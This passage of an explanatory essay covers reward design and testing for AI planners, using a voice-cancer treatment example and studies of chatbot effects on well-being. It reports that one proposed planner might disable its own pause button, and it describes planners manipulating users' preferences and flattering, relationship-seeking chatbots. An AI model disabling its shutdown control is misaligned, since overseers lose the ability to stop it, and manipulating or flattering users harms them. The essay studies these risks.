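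In the voice case, with radiation as the baseline, a patient who survives surgery and adapts after two years has a weight 0.3 above the baseline for eight years, or 2.4 in total. A limit of 0.1 would rule out surgery even if she looked forward to adapting, because the constraint treats getting used to an outcome as manipulation. A designer could avoid this by comparing the planner's advice with neutral advice about the same treatment. Adapting to surgery would then not count toward the limit, but a campaign to lower the teacher's ambitions would.

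The paper leaves the choice of baseline, the limits and the ways of measuring wants to later work. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's wants are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. The authors chose its five constraints themselves, but a planner for one person could ask her which ones she accepts. Someone who wants help becoming more patient may be happy to allow a great deal of influence.

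In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) focus on the signal that developers train on. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on what users prefer at the moment and paying too little attention to what happens to them later. They want developers to aim at long-term well-being instead, and they review evidence that it can conflict with users' immediate preferences in thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. For example, a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI found that they were more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Other research suggests that flattering chatbots make people less willing to accept their share of blame for a quarrel and to repair the relationship.

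Denton and colleagues make a strong case against using a thumbs up as a measure of well-being, though they don't claim that training on short-term approval is the only cause of these problems, and they also report benefits, including less loneliness for some users. But measuring approval over a longer period doesn't remove the incentive to change people. A planner that maximises the teacher's satisfaction over twenty years has even more reason to talk her out of teaching, because the higher satisfaction lasts longer. Long-term welfare is a safer target only if the designer measures something besides her later approval, such as whether she can still do the things she used to care about.

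### Agency as an objective

One way to do this is to reward the planner for preserving agency, which *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* defines as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. For a single person with goals g₁, g₂ and so on, agency is

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + …

where f measures how much a goal would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. With this sum, a large gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of another. The paper therefore multiplies the new value of any goal that an action makes worse by a penalty factor, ζ (zeta), and has the planner maximise the resulting total plus its ordinary reward.

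The formula penalizes the partial loss of a goal but not its complete loss. Suppose a woman has three goals worth 5, 4 and 3. An action raises the first to 9 and puts the third out of reach, reducing its value to 0. The new total is 9 + 4 + ζ × 0 = 13, which is more than the original 12. ζ has no effect here because it multiplies the value the third goal has left, which is 0. A designer could fix this by subtracting an extra penalty proportional to the size of the loss. With a penalty of 1 for each point lost, the action scores 13 − 3 = 10, which is less than 12, so the planner leaves her goals alone.

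The same paper simulates how a well-meaning adviser could narrow someone's choices. A person repeatedly chooses among four actions that bring the same reward on average. Random events push the value she places on each action up or down, and over 10,000 steps she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends whichever action it expects her to value most and raises its value to her. This nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but she ends up choosing one action almost all the time.

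A nudge this small can matter because it keeps pushing in the same direction. Random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel out, and after 10,000 steps they typically leave a value about 100 away from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 that always favours the same action adds up to 50 over the same number of steps. Having the system rely on the person's initial values slowed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the system could lower the value of an option did preserve her choices, though the paper calls this result trivial. The narrowing is partly built in, since the simulation assumes that each recommendation makes an action more attractive. The simulation shows how a feedback loop could reduce someone's options, but not how strong the effect is in real life.

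Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a planner that doesn't try to find out the person's goals at all. It considers many goals she might have and estimates the chance, V(g), that she would achieve each one if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and limited information. Her power, measured in bits, is

W = log₂ [ V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + … ]

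Here ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable options. With ζ at 2, someone who can be certain of getting whichever of two outcomes she chooses has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of achieving whichever she picks has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world, where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot treats every open square as a place she might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The test is very simple, but it shows how a planner can be helpful without a model of the person's wants. Since her actual goals don't affect its score, the planner gains nothing by persuading her to want something easier.

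However, it has to ignore how much each goal matters to her. Suppose there are eight ways the voice patient might want to be living in ten years, and all eight are possible with speech but only five without it. With ζ at 2, the sum inside the logarithm is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 for surgery and 8 × 0.4² = 1.28 for radiation, so the planner favours surgery. It would do so even if she cared only about the three ways of living that require speech. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the ways of living. If the designer split those that require speech further, bringing the total to twelve, radiation would score 1.92 while surgery stayed at 1.8, and the planner would favour radiation.

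### Whether more options make a life better

An obvious objection to maximising power is that having more options doesn't always make someone's life better. A patient who has to choose among forty treatments may choose badly. Heitzig and Potham have a good answer to this, because their measure counts what a fallible person can actually achieve. Suppose each of k options leads to a different goal, and the chance that she picks the right one follows the noisy-choice formula:

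V = exp(β) / [exp(β) + k − 1]

More options add more terms to the sum but make each goal harder to achieve. With k options, the sum k × V^ζ is largest when k is about (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1), which is about six if β and ζ are both 2. In that case the sum is 2.13 with six options and 1.57 with twenty, so the planner would keep the number of options small.

The objection is stronger when the person fully understands her options. Alice may be better off with no fast food in the house, even though she knows exactly what it is. Someone who marries or takes up a demanding vocation gives up many other ways of living, and may be happier for it. Heitzig and Potham can reply that some options destroy others. A planner whose objective includes her future power will provide the means of self-harm only if it predicts that she probably won't use them. But fast food and marriage needn't reduce her power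 this way. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* avoids part of the problem by counting only goals that promote well-being. The designer then needs an account of well-being, and a planner that ignores the person's goals was supposed to reduce that need.

Pursuing power on someone's behalf can also conflict with her authority over the planner. Heitzig and Potham's planner generally asks for confirmation and then obeys, since otherwise she wouldn't really have the choice. But they acknowledge that it might disable its own pause button if it estimates that it is very useful to her. That would be unacceptable in a medical planner, for the same reason that such a planner shouldn't operate without consent.

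Agency therefore works better as a minimum than as the thing to maximise. The planner could rule out plans that permanently close off options the person says she may want later, such as teaching, unless she agrees to give them up. She can still marry, become a nun or throw out the fast food, because the limit applies only to what the planner does.

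## Testing the objective before relying on it

Every number in a planner's reward is an estimate, so even a careful designer can end up with an objective that doesn't serve the patient. A reviewer can check for this in five ways, starting with the quickest: change the numbers, look for high-scoring plans the patient would reject, compare the planner's choices with hers, check outcomes the reward leaves out, and test again after a period of use.

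### Changing the numbers

The reviewer reruns the planner with other quality weights, discount rates and attitudes to risk, and counts how many recommendations change. The range tested for each should cover every value this patient might plausibly hold. In the table for the voice case, each treatment's score is the number of guaranteed healthy years that the patient would find as good as the treatment.

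| Quality weight | Risk-neutral: surgery, radiation | Recommendation | Square-root utility: surgery, radiation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0, 4.0 | Radiation | 1.8, 1.6 | Surgery |
| 0.6 | 3.6, 4.0 | Radiation | 2.2, 1.6 | Surgery |
| 0.7 | 4.2, 4.0 | Surgery | 2.5, 1.6 | Surgery |
| 0.9 | 5.4, 4.0 | Surgery | 3.2, 1.6 | Surgery |

For a risk-neutral patient, the recommendation switches at a weight of about 0.67. If her utility is the square root of her QALYs, the recommendation switches at about 0.44, which is below every weight in the table.

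Changing one assumption at a time can miss a problem. Suppose the designer assumes a weight of 0.7 and square-root utility. Surgery stays ahead if the designer only lowers the weight to 0.5 or only assumes the patient is risk-neutral, but with both changes radiation leads by one healthy year.

If the reviewer changes the discount rate but not the weight, the recommendation stays the same, because survivors of either treatment live ten years. But a weight from a time trade-off depends on the discount rate, so the reviewer should keep the patient's answer fixed and recalculate the weight for each rate. If a risk-neutral patient finds ten years without speech as good as six with it, counting each year 6% less than the one before is enough to switch the recommendation from radiation to surgery.

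A reward can also imply an attitude to risk that nobody chose. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a test for this. The reviewer takes a bad, a middling and a good outcome, and works out what chance of the good one, with the bad one otherwise, the reward treats as equal to the middling one for certain:

p = (middling − bad) / (good − bad)

The reviewer then asks the person what chance she would demand. In the driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, where a safe trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, p is 50/60, so the reward makes driving acceptable even if one trip in six ends in a crash. Someone who would accept only one crash in a million trips would need to score a crash at about −10 million.

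For a planner that makes many decisions, the reviewer can run a few hundred stored cases and report what share of the recommendations change. That share means little without some measure of the stakes, because thirty switches between two similar painkillers may matter less than one switch that causes a patient to lose her larynx.

### When nobody has asked the patient

Suppose the designer took a weight of 0.7 from a survey of other people and assumed risk neutrality. The planner recommends surgery, which scores 4.2 against 4 for radiation, but at a weight of 0.65 it would recommend radiation. Its recommendation of surgery is supported only for people with a weight above 0.67. Nobody knows whether this patient's weight is that high, so the reviewer should conclude that the planner has no supported recommendation for her yet.

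Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, takes the same view of medical programs in general. Researchers often treat sensitivity to the reward as a minor check, but Zhao wants it to be "a primary analysis". If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, Zhao says, researchers have found a problem with how they specified the reward and haven't shown that any policy is best.

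The share of table entries that favour surgery depends on which weights the table includes. Six of the eight entries favour surgery, but adding rows for weights of 0.3 and 0.4 would add four entries for radiation and lower the share from 75% to half. The share therefore shouldn't settle the choice, and it isn't the probability that surgery is right.

The table is more useful for deciding what to ask the patient. Surgery is better under both attitudes to risk if her weight is above 0.67, and radiation is better under both if it is below 0.44. The planner needs to ask about her attitude to risk only if her weight is between those values. If she can't answer, the reviewer should record that the recommendation depends on a default attitude to risk, and who chose that default.

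### High scores she would reject

Next, the reviewer searches for the futures that score highest, including some that neither treatment is likely to produce, and describes them to the patient. In the voice case, ten years with normal speech scores highest. Since the reward leaves out swallowing, needing a feeding tube during those years would not lower the score. If she would give up years of life to avoid the tube, the reward has failed the test.

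Pairs of futures that the planner scores equally are especially useful for testing the objective. For example, the planner gives ten years with speech the same score whether or not she can eat normally. If she clearly prefers one, the reward omits something she cares about, and the reviewer can learn this without measuring how much she values it.

Zhao's review gives examples from hospitals. A reward for short stays can favour sending patients home too early. A reward for taking medicine as prescribed can leave out whether the medicine helps.

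The patient's right to refuse needs its own test. Zhao warns against writing absolute exclusions only as large negative rewards. A reviewer can check for this mistake by removing the patient's consent from the record and multiplying the benefit of surgery by a thousand. If the planner then recommends operating, its designer has written the exclusion as a penalty instead of a constraint.

### Choices held back from the design

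A planner whose weights come from the patient's answers will usually reproduce those answers. The reviewer should therefore keep some questions out of the design and use them only for testing. Before she answers, the patient should know the relevant facts and have time to think.

The patient should also answer before she sees the planner's recommendation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK who talked to the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed a personal problem, about 75% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, and the share stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a patient who agrees with a recommendation she has just read may simply be following it.

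A planner with the wrong objective can still agree with the patient on most test questions if the questions are easy. Suppose a risk-neutral patient values a year without speech at 0.55 of a year with it, but the planner uses 0.75. The reviewer asks her nine questions, each a choice between ten years without speech and a shorter life with it, ranging from one year to nine. The planner matches her on seven of the nine, or 78%, and disagrees only at six and seven years. Yet it recommends surgery, which leaves her 0.7 healthy years worse off on average. Most of the test questions should therefore be close calls for the patient.

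The number of cases also matters. If the planner agrees with her on all of 20 randomly chosen cases, it could plausibly still disagree with her on up to about 14% of all such cases.

People answer inconsistently, so perfect agreement isn't a sensible target. Suppose the patient picks what she really prefers 88% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. If she answers the same questions twice, her answers will match about 79% of the time. A planner with a perfect model of her preferences would match 88% of her answers. A planner that matched only 60% would have failed, and the reviewer should trace the disagreements to their source before changing any weights.

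### Outcomes outside the reward

Two objectives can look equally good on the main outcome and differ on others, so checking only the main outcome can miss the difference. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares policies trained on several rewards, including one learned from clinical notes. The researchers checked whether patients in past records did worse the further their treatment departed from each policy. The link with mortality was almost equally strong for the notes-based policy (0.48) and for two policies built on more conventional rewards (about 0.50). But agreement with the notes-based policy had the strongest link with better recovery, and departures from it were linked to much larger increases in fluids and blood-pressure drugs. These links don't show that following the policy would help anyone recover, because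 doctors treat the sickest patients differently.

General AI assistants need the same kind of check, because someone can be happy with every answer and still be worse off for using the assistant. Luettgau and colleagues compared talking to a model about a personal problem with talking to it about hobbies. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday, and made it seek a relationship with some users and avoid one with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a model that affirmed users' views with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,364 Americans. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues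 paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day.

| Study | Length | Outcomes measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, follow-up after two to three weeks | Combined score for mood, anxiety, depression and well-being | No lasting gain over talking about hobbies |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Emotional health and social health | No discernible difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models |
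| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 out of 7 with the affirming model, 5.70 with the neutral one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks, follow-up two weeks later | Loneliness, emotional state and wider well-being | Slightly less loneliness without AI, no significant change in the others |

Users' approval would have been a poor guide to these results. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try three styles of model, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In the three-week experiment, people who used that style were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, though they spent about as much time with others.

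The deactivation experiment is the most relevant to a planner that runs errands and answers questions, because 84% of its participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. An assistant that supplies a good recipe has done its task, but the user may have missed a phone call with her mother as a result, and measuring the recipe's quality would not detect that.

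The effect was small, however, at 0.10 standard deviations. Participants knew how long they had to abstain. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and although the researchers adjusted for missing answers, this can't fully replace them.

The trials by Luettgau and Kirk show that people can follow an assistant's advice, or enjoy its manner, without ending up better off than with the alternative tested. They don't show that assistants have no effect on well-being, because Luettgau's comparison group also talked to a chatbot and Kirk's main comparison was between versions of one model.

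Results for specialised products may differ. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that a well-being app increased students' positive feelings but didn't reduce their negative ones in a six-week randomised trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, for about a year and linked sustained companionship use to lower well-being. However, only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and people whose lives are getting worse may use companions more.

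A reviewer should choose the outcomes before seeing any results. With 20 outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, about one will appear to change by chance even if the planner has no effect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, preregistered its questions about loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. For the voice patient, the list might include swallowing, pain, time with friends and regret about the decision.

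### Testing again after a period of use

A test that ends after one session can miss later changes in how users respond to a model. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users initially rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew, most steeply with the relationship-seeking models. About 23% of participants came to like the model less but want it more.

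Some effects also take time to appear. In the deactivation experiment, participants who had gone without AI for two weeks didn't report feeling significantly more competent or autonomous than the others when that period ended, but they did two weeks later. In *Tailored to you*, changes in how close people felt to a model, and in how competent and useful they thought it was, came mainly from repeated use.

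To find out whether a planner has changed its user, the reviewer should ask about her weights and aims before she starts using it and again months later. If her answers differ, the reviewer should ask what changed her mind and whether her earlier self would have welcomed the change. The planner fails the test if her satisfaction has risen mainly because it persuaded her to give up things she cared about.

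She could also try some weeks with the planner and some without, in random order. This would help separate the planner's effects from those of the weather or a new job. But the planner's effects may last into the weeks without it, so short breaks could hide any harm it does. Effects seem to have lasted in the deactivation experiment, where the drop in loneliness was still there two weeks later.

For the voice patient, a repeat test comes too late to change the decision. If she regrets losing her larynx, the result can only improve the planner for later patients.

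### From past records to trials

These tests mostly concern the objective. A medical planner also has to predict the effects of treatments correctly, and its recommendations have to work in a real hospital. The Evidence Ladder review sets out six levels of evidence, each depending on the ones below it.

| Level | Zhao's question, in brief | Example for the voice planner |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the problem true to clinical practice? | Does the reward include swallowing? |
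| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Did healthier patients tend to get surgery? |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Do different methods give similar survival rates? |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Does the advice hold at weights of both 0.6 and 0.7? |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Do patients who use it do better than those who don't? |
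| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Are the survival rates still right after treatments improve? |

Most research stays on the lower levels. Zhao describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Intensive-care researchers commonly train programs on one or two databases and then estimate from records how well the policies would do. Studies of health apps more often randomise people, but they tend to measure an immediate response, such as whether someone went for a walk, rather than lasting health. The review doesn't count how many systems have reached trials, and it couldn't give a reliable rate because it is one author's selective reading of the literature. Researchers tested the ventilator and sepsis programs described earlier only on past records, but the diabetes program reached a proof-of-concept trial.

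A good result on past records may not show better decisions. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) reviewed 246 articles and asked whether programs that seem to beat doctors in simulations based on such records improve on them or imitate flawed past treatment in a complicated way.

Zhao proposes that researchers publish an "evidence card" with each system, listing every part of the reward, who helped choose it, how the policy changes with the weights, and the highest level of evidence reached. A hospital considering the voice planner might most need to know from the card that nobody has yet tried the planner with a patient.

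### What testing cannot show

No test of this kind can prove that what the patient wants on reflection is good for her. If a planner matches all her considered choices, a desire theorist may call it aligned, but a hedonist will still want to know how she will feel. Measuring her mood or loneliness doesn't settle the dispute, because the reviewer must first decide how much those things matter.

A good average result doesn't show that a planner is good for a particular person. When participants in the deactivation experiment described how two weeks without AI had affected their social lives, 41.5% of responses mentioned improvement, 42.3% reported little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed effects. In the voice case, the patient can't tell from her own outcome whether the planner chose well. If she dies after surgery, nobody can observe whether radiation would have saved her.

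Testing also covers only the outcomes the reviewer thought to measure and the plans the planner could reach at the time. Suppose a hospital takes an objective that passed every test for choosing between surgery and radiation, and uses it in a planner that also controls the patient's diet, sleep and visitors. The new planner can raise its score in ways nobody has examined, so the reviewer has to test the objective again.
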